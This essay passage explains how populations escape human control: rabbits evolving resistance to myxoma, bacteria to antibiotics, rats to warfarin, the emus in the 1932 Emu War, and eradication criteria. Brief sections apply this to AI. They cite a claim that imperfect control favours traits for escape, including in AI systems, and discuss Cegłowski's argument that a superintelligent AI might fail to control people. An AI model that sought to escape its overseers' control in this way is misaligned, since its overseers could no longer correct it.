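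Small fences worked much better. In the 1880s the pastoralist James Moseley ringed a South Australian sheep station with wire netting and fenced off the water, and the rabbits died of thirst in the first heatwave. The owner of one property can inspect the whole fence and remove the few rabbits that get in, but people could not maintain a fence that ran for hundreds of kilometres.

### The myxoma virus

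A virus that spread by itself was the first method to work on a large scale. The myxoma virus comes from a South American forest rabbit, in which it causes little more than a lump on the skin. In European rabbits it causes myxomatosis, which is usually fatal. Mosquitoes and other biting insects carry the virus between rabbits on their mouthparts.

Researchers came close to giving up on myxoma virus, according to Kerr, Liu and colleagues (2015) in *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses*. Field releases in the 1930s failed, the first of them in very dry country with no mosquitoes. Between March and November 1950 researchers tried again at five sites in the Murray Valley in south-eastern Australia, and the virus again seemed to die out. In December it reappeared, and over the summer it spread across much of the south-east. Floods had allowed mosquitoes to breed in country that was normally dry,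 and the rabbits were crowded and had no immunity. Landholders probably helped the virus spread by moving infected rabbits.

Some places lost 99 percent or more of their rabbits. One group of researchers drove for days through former rabbit country and saw only occasional survivors. People had found the right virus, but they had not foreseen that it would work that summer, and the floods contributed a good deal to its success.

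Using a virus avoids much of the problem of rising effort, because nobody has to find each rabbit. But a virus needs rabbits to spread, so it is unlikely to kill the last ones. The first outbreak faded in the autumn of 1951, partly because cooler weather reduced the number of mosquitoes and partly because so few susceptible rabbits were left to infect.

The myxoma virus also evolved. The strain that researchers released killed about 99.8 percent of the rabbits it infected, but *Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents* reports that slightly milder strains dominated within two years, even though people were still releasing highly lethal ones. The milder strains killed 90 to 99 percent of infected rabbits, but more slowly. Those rabbits stayed infectious for longer, so more mosquitoes could pick up the virus and carry it to other rabbits.

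The virologist Frank Fenner and colleagues followed this change by collecting virus from the field and injecting each sample into a few laboratory rabbits, usually five or six. These rabbits came from stock that the epidemics had not affected, so a change in death rates had to come from the virus. The researchers sorted the samples into grades:

| Virulence grade | Share of laboratory rabbits killed | Average survival time |
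|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 13 days or less |
| 2 | 95–99% | 14–16 days |
| 3A | 90–95% | 17–22 days |
| 3B | 70–90% | 23–29 days |
| 4 | 50–70% | 29–50 days |
| 5 | under 50% | not determined |

In laboratory tests, mosquitoes transmitted grade 4 virus best. Grade 1 killed the rabbit too soon, while the immune system quickly brought grade 5 under control. Yet in the wild, grade 3 was the most common for about thirty years, with smaller numbers of grade 4. Kerr and colleagues think this was most likely because the rabbits were evolving too. A resistant rabbit suffers a milder illness from the same virus, so a strain has to be more virulent to keep that rabbit infectious for as long. *Genomic and phenotypic characterization of myxoma virus from Great Britain* likewise suggests that resistance in rabbits probably favoured more virulent strains, which helps to explain why the virus did not become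 harmless.

The clearest evidence of resistance comes from Lake Urana. Researchers there collected rabbits from each new generation before they had caught the disease and infected them with the same strain in the laboratory. Over seven yearly outbreaks, the death rate fell from 90 percent to 26 percent. If every wild rabbit caught that strain once a year, and λ were otherwise 3, 90 percent would be well above the removal threshold of two thirds and 26 percent far below it.

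Between 1968 and 1971, the disease infected about 75 percent of the young rabbits over three months old at Lake Urana each year. Of those infected, 60 percent recovered, so the disease killed about 30 percent of this age group. That still helped farmers, but any further removal had to come from hunger, predators or people.

Cooke and colleagues combined 37 such tests from 1950 to 1995 on a scale that adjusts for the strength of the virus. In the first ten years, resistance rose by about 2.4 standard deviations. This means, roughly, that a virus that would have killed 99 percent of the original rabbits would have killed only half of their descendants. Resistance then levelled off for ten to fifteen years, perhaps because crowding and hunger were killing many of the young rabbits that had survived the disease.

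The second rise followed another human intervention. From 1968 researchers released European rabbit fleas, which can carry the virus in winter when there are few mosquitoes. Rabbit numbers fell again, resistance rose again, and the population began to recover. The geneticist J. M. Rendel had predicted that the fleas would slow the evolution of resistance. If the disease killed nearly every rabbit that caught it, more of the next generation would descend from rabbits that had avoided infection, and these had no special resistance to pass on. Resistance did develop more slowly in Britain, where fleas carried the virus from the start. In Australia it also rose more slowly after the fleas arrived than it had in the 1950s.

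By the 1990s, most wild rabbits in tests recovered easily from the strain that had once killed almost all of them, according to *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia*. Natural selection had favoured rabbits that could survive the virus, just as it favours bacteria that can survive antibiotics. It also favoured strains of the virus that spread well, whether or not they killed as many rabbits as farmers wanted.

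### Later viruses and the present cost

Estimates of how far the rabbits had recovered by the early 1990s differ widely. Kerr and colleagues cite an estimate of perhaps 5 percent of the former population in farming areas and 25 percent in the drier rangelands. The Commonwealth of Australia puts the recovery at about half of the former level. Nobody knows how many rabbits there were in 1950, so neither estimate can be precise, but both put the population below its former level after forty years of evolution.

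In 1991 CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, began testing a second virus, which causes rabbit haemorrhagic disease. In 1995 the virus escaped from a quarantine site on Wardang Island in South Australia, and by the winter of 1996 it had spread to Victoria, New South Wales, Western Australia and the Northern Territory. It worked best in dry areas, because in cooler, wetter ones a harmless relative of the virus had already made many rabbits immune.

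Researchers deliberately released another strain, K5, in 2017. A further variant, RHDV2, had already arrived in about 2014 without an official release. It closely resembled one from Portugal, and *Domestic European Rabbits Oryctolagus cuniculus* raises the possibility that air passengers carried it on their clothes or shoes. People contained the viruses no better than they had contained the rabbits, but these failures helped farmers.

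New viruses have let people reduce rabbit numbers again each time the old ones weakened, but there is little time to prepare each replacement. In an article for CSIRO, Janssen (2025) quotes the rabbit researcher Tanja Strive as saying that a virus starts to lose its effect after about 10 to 15 years. Finding, testing and registering a new one takes about 8 to 10 years. If researchers don't start looking until rabbits are visibly recovering, the population can grow for most of a decade before the next virus is ready. Strive expected numbers to start rising again around 2025.

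Researchers can now grow the newer viruses in cultured rabbit liver cells, which should make testing faster. In July 2026 the Australian Government's *New national partnership to strengthen rabbit biocontrol* announced an A$4 million search for new variants, which is the first phase of the work.

Australia has no official count of its rabbits. The Commonwealth of Australia explains that an exact figure is hard to give because numbers rise and fall with drought, food and disease. Smithsonian Magazine's *How Two Dozen Rabbits Started an Ecological Invasion in Australia* puts the population at 200 million. AuctionsPlus, an online livestock marketplace, gives the same number and compares it with 10 billion a century ago, but that older figure is very uncertain. Kerr and colleagues think there were probably hundreds of millions before 1950, and possibly ten times as many.

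The cost to farmers is better documented. The newest official estimate is A$197 million a year, averaged over the five years to 2020–21. It comes from Hafi, Arthur and colleagues, in *Cost of established pest animals and weeds to Australian agricultural producers*, a study by the agriculture department's research bureau. Landholders spend about A$82 million of that on control, and about A$114 million is lost production. The total leaves out damage to native plants and animals, and Hafi and colleagues warn of considerable uncertainty.

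Even so, the improvement is very large. Janssen puts the cost before biological control at close to A$2 billion a year, about ten times the present figure. *Primary producers and threatened species get big lift from rabbit biocontrol* (2022) describes a report that values the benefits to farming at A$81.8 billion over 60 years, or about A$1.4 billion a year. The report also projects that newer strains of the haemorrhagic disease virus will save another A$4 billion over 30 years. These totals depend on assumptions about how much damage rabbits would have done without the viruses, but even a tenth of the savings would far exceed the cost of a A$4 million research programme.

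Human intelligence was essential to suppressing the rabbits with viruses. Rabbits could not invent a defence against a virus, and shooting and fencing alone had never achieved anything similar. But people have to keep renewing the suppression. Janssen writes that the viruses "are not an eradication tool", and nobody has eradicated rabbits from the mainland.

People have eradicated rabbits from some islands. *Deen Maar Island Is Officially Rabbit-Free* (Premier of Victoria, March 2026) announced that no one had detected a rabbit for two years on Deen Maar, off Victoria's south-west coast. The island's rabbits were the same species as the mainland's, but the sea kept others from replacing them.

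## Bacteria and the evolution of resistance

Wild rabbits took about ten years to evolve strong resistance to the myxoma virus. Bacteria can become resistant to an antibiotic, a drug that kills them or stops them growing, within days. They divide far more often than rabbits breed, and a serious infection can contain a billion or more. No bacterium understands the drug or plans a response to it. The population survives because a few of its members already have differences that happen to protect them.

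### The supply of resistant mutants

A bacterium copies its DNA each time it divides, and occasionally there is an error, or mutation, in the copy. Most mutations are useless or harmful, but one might change the protein that a drug attacks, so that the drug no longer sticks to it. If a population has *N* cells, and each new cell has a chance *μ* of acquiring a mutation of this kind, the expected number of new resistant cells is

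*N* × *μ*.

If an infection contains a billion bacteria and the resistance mutation rate is one in a hundred million, about ten bacteria will be resistant before treatment starts. The chance that none are is *e*⁻¹⁰, or about one in 22,000. In a herd of 100,000 large animals with the same mutation rate, the chance that any animal was resistant would be about one in a thousand.

If the drug kills all the other bacteria, the ten survivors need about 27 doublings to become a billion again. At twenty minutes per doubling, that takes nine hours. Bacteria usually grow more slowly in a patient, and the immune system may kill the last ten, which is one reason a single drug often works.

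Adding a second drug makes it far less likely that any bacteria will survive. If resistance to each drug requires a separate mutation, and each mutation has a rate of one in a hundred million, the chance that a given cell has both is one in ten thousand trillion. The chance that a billion cells include one with both is about one in ten million. This works only if the doctor gives both drugs together. If the doctor gives the first, waits for the infection to return and then gives the second, the new infection consists of a billion bacteria that resist the first drug, and about ten of them also resist the second.

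This calculation assumes that the two kinds of resistance arise independently, but often they don't. Bacteria can pick up genes from one another, even across species, through horizontal gene transfer. As the technology website Stuff points out, a bacterium that gains a resistance gene this way can become resistant without a new mutation of its own. Many of these genes travel on plasmids, small loops of DNA that can carry resistance to several drugs at once. If one cell in a million picked up a plasmid with both resistance genes, a thousand cells in a billion would survive both drugs.

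A single mutation can also protect against more than one drug. *Deciphering Common Genetic Pathways to Antibiotic Resistance in Escherichia coli* compared bacteria that had evolved resistance to three different antibiotics and found 22 DNA sites shared by all three groups. Some of these sites control pumps that push drugs out of the cell, and a pump may work on drugs that have little else in common.

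### Luria and Delbrück's experiment

Biologists once did not know whether resistant bacteria existed before treatment or whether exposure made some of them resistant. In 1943, Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück settled the question for one case, the resistance of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* to a bacteriophage (phage), a virus that infects bacteria. Greenspan and Kukan (2024) explain how the experiment worked in *Historical Highlight*.

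Luria and Delbrück grew bacteria in separate small cultures, exposed them all to the virus and counted the survivors. If the virus caused resistance, every cell would have the same small chance of becoming resistant, and the cultures would have similar numbers of survivors. If resistance came from mutations while the cultures were growing, the numbers would depend on when each mutation occurred. A mutant that appeared ten doublings before the end would leave 1,024 resistant descendants, while one that appeared two doublings before the end would leave four. Most cultures would therefore have few survivors, and an occasional one would have a great many.

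For comparison, they took ten samples from a single large culture, where the counts should differ only by chance in sampling. In three such experiments, the variance, a measure of how widely the counts spread, was 3.8, 15 and 27. Across the separate cultures, it ranged from 40.8 to 3,498. Zero was the most common count in the separate cultures, but one or a few had hundreds of survivors. The survivors had therefore become resistant before they were exposed to the virus.

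Ten is also a low estimate for the infection with a billion bacteria, because it includes only the cells that mutated in the latest round of division, not those that inherited resistance from earlier mutants.

Researchers still measure mutation rates with this method. *Population Dynamics of a Two Phages–One Host Infection System* used forty small cultures for each of two viruses and counted those in which nothing grew. If 37 percent of cultures have no survivors, the cultures averaged one mutation each, because *e*⁻¹ is about 0.37.

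Luria and Delbrück warned that other bacteria might behave differently, and some do. About half of bacteria may have a CRISPR-Cas system, which can store fragments of a virus's DNA after an attack and pass them on to the cell's descendants. The strain in the 1943 experiment happened to lack a working one. Greenspan and Kukan think the results would have been harder to interpret if the strain had had one.

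### The giant antibiotic plate

In 2016 Michael Baym and colleagues built a dish large enough for people to watch bacteria evolve as they moved across it. *In Vitro Resistance-Predicting Studies and In Vitro Resistance-Related Parameters* describes the device, a 120 by 60 centimetre acrylic plate. The researchers filled it with bands of jelly with increasing amounts of antibiotic, and covered these with a softer layer that bacteria could swim through. They put the bacteria in a band with no drug. When the food there ran out, resistant mutants moved into the next band, where food was plentiful and nothing else could grow. Their descendants filled that band, and some had further mutations that let them enter the next one. The plate was big enough for an experiment to run for up to sixty days.

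*Spatial structure*, a review of how microbes live in communities, notes that Baym's team used *E. coli* and the antibiotic trimethoprim. *Beta-lactamase dependent and independent evolutionary paths to high-level ampicillin resistance* reports a later experiment that used ampicillin on the same kind of plate. The first dose was twice what it took to stop the original strain, and each later dose was five times the one before. Within nine days, the bacteria had reached the strongest band, at 250 times the dose that had stopped their ancestors. Some could tolerate more than 400 times as much ampicillin as the original strain.

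The intermediate doses helped the bacteria evolve resistance to the strongest one. Suppose surviving the strongest dose requires four mutations, each with a one in a hundred million chance of occurring in a given cell. A billion bacteria that met that dose directly would have about one chance in 10²³ of including a cell with all four. On a plate with bands of increasing dose, the first mutant can multiply to a billion before its descendants need the second mutation, and about ten of them will have it.

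Bacteria can also adapt to survive very strong doses of an antibiotic. *Laboratory Evolution of Antimicrobial Resistance in Bacteria to Develop Rational Treatment Strategies* describes experiments that expose bacteria to 100 to 200 times the dose that normally stops their growth, usually for about five hours, and then let the survivors grow back. By repeating this cycle, Van den Bergh and colleagues produced 40 strains of *E. coli* that were 1,000 to 10,000 times better at persistence. Persistent cells do not grow while the drug is present, but they survive, often by lying dormant, and start growing again once it is gone.

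### Selection for escape as a general rule

The same process can affect any population that people try to control. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* announces work by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. It states that any attempt to control reproduction will favour traits that allow escape unless the control is perfect, and it applies this to AI systems as well as to bacteria and pests.

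Resistance can be hard to notice after the first treatment. Suppose that ten bacteria in a billion are resistant, and that a treatment kills all but one in 100,000 of the others. The first treatment kills 99.999 percent of the population, leaving about 10,000 susceptible bacteria and the ten resistant ones, so only about one survivor in a thousand is resistant. But when the survivors have grown back to a billion, about a million are resistant. A second treatment again leaves about 10,000 susceptible bacteria, but the million resistant ones also survive and make up 99 percent of the remaining population.

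The rule applies only if the measure is incomplete and the differences that help the survivors are heritable. If a treatment kills every cell, none are left to pass on resistance. If cells survive only because they were in an abscess that the drug did not reach, their descendants are as susceptible as they were. The same was true of rabbits that the myxoma virus never reached, but not of rats that survived poison because of an inherited trait.

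Even when both conditions hold, selection can only multiply variants that exist. Doctors have treated strep throat with penicillin for about eighty years, and the bacterium that causes it has still not become resistant to that drug. Nobody could have predicted this from its numbers and growth rate alone.

### The present burden

The World Health Organization (WHO)'s *Global antibiotic resistance surveillance report 2025* draws on more than 23 million confirmed infections. In 2023, one in six laboratory-confirmed bacterial infections was resistant to antibiotics, according to *WHO warns of widespread resistance to common antibiotics worldwide* (2025), a notice from the Pan American Health Organization. Between 2018 and 2023, resistance rose for more than 40 percent of the antibiotics that WHO monitored, by an average of 5 to 15 percent a year.

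Newer figures from WHO and the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control are also poor. Resistant infections with *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common hospital bacterium, rose by about 72 percent between 2019 and 2025, or more than 9 percent a year, according to Global Issues' *Patients running out of options as antibiotics stop working against common infections* (2026). The target was a 5 percent cut. *E. coli* infections that resist cephalosporins, a widely used group of antibiotics, rose by more than 16 percent, against a target of a 10 percent cut.

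Resistance contributed to about 4.7 million deaths in 2021, according to a global study that Akhila Kosaraju cites in an article for GARDP (2026), a partnership that develops antibiotics. Resistance directly caused about 1.1 million of these deaths, meaning that those patients would probably have lived if their infections had been treatable. The other patients also had resistant infections, but might have died even without the resistance. EconoTimes' *WHO Finds AMR Plans Lag as Study Projects 39.1 Million Deaths* (2026) reports that the same research group projects 39.1 million deaths from resistance between 2025 and 2050, with a range of about 33 to 46 million.

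These estimates rely heavily on models because many hospitals cannot test for resistance, and the true toll may be higher in some places. Gavi's *Drug resistance could be behind twice as many Asian hospital deaths* describes a study that followed 10,000 patients in 19 Asian countries. Resistance accounted for a much larger share of deaths from severe hospital infections than earlier models had estimated.

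Still, five in six infections were not resistant. Antibiotics have suppressed bacterial disease for about eighty years, and surgeons and cancer doctors depend on them every day. People have to keep working to maintain this control, as they do with rabbits.

### Using several drugs at once

Combination therapy uses several drugs at once so that a mutant resistant to one still dies from another. In the late 1940s, doctors found that streptomycin helped people with tuberculosis at first, but resistant bacteria soon multiplied in many of them. Adding a second drug made this much less common. Standard treatment for ordinary tuberculosis now begins with four drugs and usually lasts six months. Combination therapy suits this disease particularly well because tuberculosis bacteria become resistant almost entirely through their own mutations, not through genes from other bacteria. It is therefore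 much safer to assume that resistance to each drug arises independently in tuberculosis bacteria than in *E. coli*.

HIV is a virus, but the calculation is similar. Suppose it infects 100 million new cells a day and makes any particular copying error once in 30,000 copies, roughly realistic figures for an untreated patient. If one error is enough to make the virus resistant to a drug, about 3,300 resistant copies appear every day. A copy with two particular errors appears about once every nine days, and one with three about once in 740 years. Treatment with a single drug failed quickly, but combinations of three, which doctors introduced widely in the mid-1990s, can suppress the virus for decades. They do not eradicate it, because HIV also lies dormant in some cells, and it usually returns within weeks if the patient stops treatment.

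Drug combinations can fail too. A patient whose virus already resists two of the three drugs is in effect taking only one. Missed doses cause a similar problem, because some drugs stay in the body longer than others, and eventually only the longest-lasting one is still acting.

### Using fewer antibiotics

Another approach is to use antibiotics less. Resistance often slows a bacterium's growth when the drug is absent, so susceptible strains may become more common again. But the gains from a modest cut seem small. In *Burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance associated with modifiable human antibiotic consumption*, Singer and colleagues (2026) compared antibiotic use and resistance across 114 countries, with data from more than 30 million bacterial samples. They estimate that a 10 percent cut in use would be associated with about 38,000 fewer deaths a year, which is about 3 percent of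 the deaths that resistance directly causes and 0.5 percent of all deaths from bacterial disease.

Singer and colleagues compared whole countries, so other differences between them may have affected the result. Using less also has a drawback, because some patients who need antibiotics already go without. Testing would help doctors tell who needs which drug, but only 36 percent of countries have a national reference laboratory equipped to test the selected bacteria and fungi, according to WHO's *More countries have antimicrobial resistance plans but patients still lack testing* (2026). Overuse also persists because the person who takes an antibiotic gets most of the benefit while everyone shares the harm.

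### Antibiotics designed with AI

People can also invent new drugs faster. In August 2025, a team led by James Collins at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology announced two antibiotics designed with generative AI. MIT News' *Using generative AI, researchers design compounds that can kill drug-resistant bacteria* describes how the team narrowed down more than 36 million possible compounds. About 7 million of the designs were for gonorrhoea. Computer screening reduced these to about 1,000, and the researchers asked chemical suppliers to make 80 of them, but the suppliers could make only two. One of these, NG1, killed the bacteria in a laboratory dish and worked in mice.

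The other 29 million designs were for *Staphylococcus aureus*, which causes many hospital infections. The team managed to make 22 of them, and six worked well in the dish. The best, DN1, cleared a drug-resistant skin infection in mice.

*Going after gonorrhea with artificial intelligence* (Breindl, 2026) reports on more candidates, which worked in mice and in a vagina-on-a-chip, a small device that imitates human tissue. As of June 2026, no AI-designed antibiotic had become a drug that helps patients, according to Nature's *AI is taking on antibiotic resistance*. Halicin, which researchers found with AI in 2020, was still in preclinical testing, according to *Recent advancements in artificial intelligence applications for the mitigation of antimicrobial resistance*, a 2026 review. Kosaraju puts the chance that an early compound becomes an approved drug at one or two in 10,000, rising to about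 one in ten for compounds that reach human trials. Kosaraju runs Phare Bio, which is developing NG1 and DN1, and so has an interest in their success.

In October 2026, the biotechnology company Radical Numerics (2026) announced that doctors had given a patient with an antibiotic-resistant infection phages designed by its Omnii-1 model. The patient had no satisfactory alternative, so the doctors could use the phages outside a clinical trial. The phage mixture eliminated the patient's bacteria in the laboratory, but the company has not disclosed whether the patient improved (EconoTimes, *Radical Numerics Says AI-Designed Phages Were Given to One Patient*, 2026). Bacteria can also evolve resistance to phages, as those in Luria and Delbrück's experiment did.

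AI can make the search for drugs much faster, but any new drug that leaves some bacteria alive will also select for resistance. The outcome depends on whether people can replace or combine drugs faster than bacteria become resistant. Faster discovery makes that more likely, though clinical trials still take years.

### Whether selection is a rival kind of intelligence

The chemist Leslie Orgel had a rule that "evolution is cleverer than you are". Collins similarly describes the contest as "our wits against the genes of superbugs". If selection is a kind of intelligence, it may be more intelligent than people are, and the failures of antibiotics may then not count against the claim that the more intelligent side wins.

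Selection produces things that look well engineered, such as enzymes that cut penicillin apart. It also tests an enormous number of variants. Collins's Antibiotics-AI Project has screened more than 70 billion molecules by computer but has physically tested only about 38,000 against bacteria. A litre of broth can hold a trillion bacteria, and each one exposed to a drug is a physical test of one variant. Computers don't yet make up for this difference in physical testing. *Artificial Intelligence in the Fight Against Antimicrobial Resistance*, a 2026 review, finds that current AI systems have limited ability to reproduce how resistance evolves.

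Natural selection cannot favor a mutation for its future usefulness. Combination therapy works because of this limit. A bacterium resistant to only one of two drugs dies from the other, so it leaves no descendants that could acquire the second mutation. An intelligent opponent who knew that both drugs were coming could prepare for both.

Calling selection intelligent would also make it almost impossible to test whether greater intelligence reliably gives control, because any population that survived could count as intelligent. The bacteria in an infection do not predict or plan, and they are not an organised group, so people are clearly more intelligent than they are. Yet bacteria still often escape human control. Orgel's rule is more useful as a warning that large-scale trial and error can find solutions a designer has overlooked.

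### Parasites that steer their hosts

Selection can also produce the ability to manipulate other organisms. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research gives rabies as evidence that this does not require superior intelligence. The rabies virus, which has only five genes, travels along a dog's nerves to the brain, where it can make the dog aggressive. It also gets into the dog's saliva, so a bite can pass it to another animal. Strains that made their hosts more likely to bite, or that reached the saliva in larger amounts, would have left more copies of themselves.

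The rabies virus's control over a dog counts as direction, the grade of control that people mostly lack over wild gorillas. The dog's intelligence doesn't protect it, because the virus acts directly on its brain. The same is true of a person with rabies, who may become agitated and confused and almost always dies once symptoms appear.

But the virus's control is very narrow. It promotes a few behaviours for a few days and usually kills the host. It also spreads poorly through humans, who very rarely pass it on. And people can learn about the virus and act before it reaches the brain. In 1885, Louis Pasteur gave a rabies vaccine to a boy bitten by a dog, and the boy survived. Vaccination and wound care now prevent the disease in nearly everyone who gets them in time.

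## Emus, rats and the problem of the last survivors

Rabbits and bacteria can outlast attempts to control them by breeding quickly and evolving. Neither process could have helped the emus of Western Australia in 1932, because the army's campaign against them lasted only about five weeks. Emus are large, flightless and easy to see on open ground. Their main advantage was that they could scatter and run.

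### The Emu War

Many of the farmers around Campion, on the dry edge of Western Australia's wheat belt, were veterans of the First World War. Wheat prices were already falling when about 20,000 emus arrived late in 1932. Emus often move in from the inland after breeding. The birds ate and spoiled the crops and left gaps in the fences, which let rabbits in. The veterans knew what machine guns could do, so they asked the defence minister, Sir George Pearce, to send some. Pearce agreed, and thought the birds would make good target practice.

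Major G. P. W. Meredith and two soldiers brought two Lewis guns and 10,000 rounds of ammunition to kill enough emus to protect the harvest. On 2 November they found about 50 emus, but the birds were out of range. Local settlers tried to drive them into an ambush, but the birds split into small groups and ran. Two days later, more than 1,000 emus approached a dam where the gunners were hiding. The gunners waited until the birds were close, but the gun jammed after they had killed twelve, and the rest scattered. Meredith also mounted a gun on a truck, but the truck could not catch up with the emus, and the ride was too rough for the gunner to fire.

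By 8 November the soldiers had fired 2,500 rounds and killed between 50 and 500 birds. Pearce withdrew them, then sent them back after more complaints from farmers. By early December they were killing about 100 emus a week. Meredith reported 986 kills from 9,860 rounds, which is suspiciously neat at exactly ten rounds per bird. Even if the figure is right, it is only about 5 percent of the 20,000 emus. Meredith also claimed that exactly 2,500 wounded birds had died later, but the historian Greg Beyer thinks this is probably a large exaggeration.

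Machine guns work best against a dense crowd that stays in range. An emu can run at nearly 50 kilometres an hour, so in one minute it can cover about 800 metres, roughly the effective range of a Lewis gun. Each time the gunners surprised a flock, they had a minute or so of useful fire before they had to find another. Killing 1,000 emus would take one successful ambush if the birds were in a single flock, but 100 if they were in groups of ten. The emus only had to scatter when frightened, which required no planning.

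Farmers asked for soldiers again in 1934, 1943 and 1948, and the government refused each time. A bounty on emus, which dated from 1923, worked much better. Over six months in 1934, people claimed 57,034 bounties, or about 2,200 a week, more than twenty times the soldiers' rate in December 1932. The comparison is a little unfair, since the bounty hunters must have covered a much larger area than Campion. But that coverage was also a strength of the bounty, which paid people already spread across the country to shoot whatever emus they came across. Farmers also built fences, which kept emus out of the wheat without anyone having to find them.

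### The argument from emus

The programmer and essayist Maciej Cegłowski uses the Emu War to argue against fears of superintelligence in *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), the text of a talk replying to Nick Bostrom's book of the same name. He first argues that Stephen Hawking could not have talked an unwilling cat into a carrier, however well he understood cats. Albert Einstein could have forced the cat in, but the outcome would not have depended on his intelligence. Cegłowski then uses the emus to extend the argument to organised groups, since even people "using all their wiles and technology" can fail against less intelligent creatures. By the same reasoning, an AI far more intelligent than people might struggle to make them do what it wanted.

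Cegłowski exaggerates the Australian effort for comic effect. He describes motorised units in fast pickup trucks with machine guns on the back, but the real soldiers mounted one gun on one truck and never fired it from there. Three men with two guns were a tiny part of what Australia could have sent. One abandoned campaign is also weak evidence of what the more intelligent side can achieve over repeated attempts, and the bounty hunters killed far more emus two years later.

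Sealers and settlers had already hunted two small kinds of emu to extinction in the early nineteenth century, one on King Island and the other on Kangaroo Island, both off the south coast of Australia. They had no machine guns and no plan to exterminate the birds. A frightened emu on the mainland could keep running, but King Island is only about 65 kilometres long, so an emu there soon reached the sea.

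The Emu War is therefore poor evidence that humans could not control emus. It better supports the narrower claim that a more intelligent agent still has to reach its opponents to control them. When the opponents are scattered, this can take more resources than the agent is willing to commit.

### Why rats persist in cities

City rats live much closer to the people who want to kill them than the emus did, often under the same roof, yet cities still struggle to reduce their numbers. In *Increasing rat numbers in cities are linked to climate warming*, Richardson, McCoy and colleagues (2025) used public complaints and inspection records to track rats in 16 cities for an average of about 12 years. Rat sightings rose in 11 of the cities, including Washington, New York and Amsterdam, and fell only in New Orleans, Louisville and Tokyo. The increases were larger in cities that had warmed more, had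 denser human populations or had less vegetation. Richer cities did no better than poorer ones.

Complaints are an imperfect measure, because a city that makes reporting easier may receive more complaints without having more rats. Richardson and colleagues reduced this problem by leaving out cities that had clearly changed their reporting methods. Studies in Chicago, Barcelona and three Dutch cities have also found that complaints correspond closely to the number of rats researchers trap.

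Rats are hard to poison partly because they are wary. A brown rat often avoids an unfamiliar food for days and then eats only a little. If it soon feels ill, it avoids that food in future. A fast-acting poison can therefore teach the survivors to leave the bait alone. People got around this in about 1950 with anticoagulants, poisons that stop blood from clotting. A rat feels no ill effects for several days, so it keeps eating the bait until it has had a fatal dose.

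Rats then evolved resistance. Warfarin, the first widely used anticoagulant, blocks an enzyme that recycles vitamin K, which the body needs to make blood clot. Some rats have a mutation that changes the enzyme so that warfarin no longer blocks it properly. Resistant rats turned up on a Scottish farm in 1958, only about ten years after warfarin went on sale. Chemists developed stronger anticoagulants, but some rats now resist several of those too. The poisons selected for rats that could survive them, as happens with bacteria, though it took years instead of days.

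Cities also provide plenty of food and shelter. Rats can live in sewers, wall cavities and small patches of soil around street trees, where poison and traps may not reach them. Like rabbits, rats that survive a poisoning campaign have more food each and breed faster. New York greatly increased its use of rat poison between 2014 and 2019, but sightings kept rising.

Richardson and colleagues recommend making cities less suitable for rats, mainly by keeping food waste away from them. In late 2023 and early 2024, New York began requiring buildings in some neighbourhoods to put their rubbish in containers instead of leaving bags on the pavement. Early figures suggest complaints there may have fallen.

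If a city concentrates its rat control on some districts, such as wealthy ones, rats from neglected districts nearby can move in and replace those it kills. Richardson and colleagues think most cities are unlikely ever to eradicate their rats.

### Six criteria for eradication

A city that removes 90 percent of its rats has suppressed them very well but has not eradicated them. Bomford and O'Brien, in *Eradication of Australia's Vertebrate Pests*, give six criteria for deciding whether to attempt eradication. The first three are essential, and the others help decide whether eradication is a better choice than continued control.

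1. People must remove animals faster than the population can replace them, at every density. They have to stay above the removal threshold even when only a few animals are left. On Raoul Island, New Zealand, removing the goats took 12 years. In that time the survivors learned to avoid hunters and dogs, the vegetation grew back, and the goats doubled their birth rate.
2. No animals can come in from outside. This includes farm animals and pets that escape, as well as animals that hunters release for sport. California had 27 "successful" eradications of insects, but 15 of them were of the same species of fruit fly.
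3. Every animal that could breed must be at risk. If some animals never enter traps, more traps of the same kind will not remove them. On Kapiti Island, also in New Zealand, people cleared the possums with a mixture of traps, poison and specially trained dogs.
4. People must be able to detect the animals when there are very few of them. Otherwise they cannot tell whether they have finished.
5. The benefits must justify the cost after discounting, which means treating a future benefit as worth less than the same benefit today. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, a dollar saved in 30 years is worth about six cents now.
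6. The social and political conditions must be suitable. Landowners have to let the hunters in, for example, and the public has to tolerate the killing.

Bomford and O'Brien judged that rabbits on the Australian mainland meet the second criterion, because the sea keeps out new ones. But the mainland is so large that people probably cannot put every rabbit at risk or find the last few, and the expense would be enormous. Unlike rabbits, feral goats also fail the second criterion, because domestic goats keep escaping.

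The ecologist Michael Usher, whom Bomford and O'Brien cite, thought that how far a species disperses often matters more than how fast it breeds. In Britain, trappers eradicated muskrats and coypus, two large rodents that breed quickly but do not spread far. A campaign against mink failed because mink travel much further, even though they breed more slowly. If breeding rate had decided the outcome, mink should have been the easiest of the three to remove. Three species are a small sample, but they help to separate the effects of fast breeding and wide dispersal, which usually occur together. Usher also thought that mobility explains why people have so rarely managed to control birds.

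### The last survivors

Suppose an island has 50,000 rats and a poisoning campaign kills 99.9 percent of them. About 50 survive, and if their number doubles ten times, there will be about 51,000.

To see how thorough the campaign has to be, let *q* be the chance that any one rat escapes, and *N* the number of rats. If each rat's escape is independent of the others, the chance that none survives is

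(1 − *q*)^*N*, or approximately *e*^(−*Nq*).

For a 95 percent chance of leaving no rats, the expected number of survivors, *Nq*, has to be about 0.05. With 50,000 rats, each rat's chance of escape can be only about one in a million. If one survivor were expected, the chance of leaving none would be only 37 percent.

Combining methods helps, as it does with antibiotics. Poison and traps that each independently miss one rat in a thousand would together miss one in a million. But a rat that is wary of new food may also be wary of new objects, and so may avoid both the poison and the traps.

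In practice, rats often escape together. For example, a helicopter might fail to drop bait in one gully, and every rat there might survive. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance of missing a gully with 20 rats, and the poison kills all the others. The expected number of survivors is one, but the chance of complete success is 95 percent instead of 37. This makes eradication more achievable than the one-in-a-million figure suggests. If the team spreads enough bait for every rat to find and eat a fatal dose, the main remaining task is to avoid gaps.

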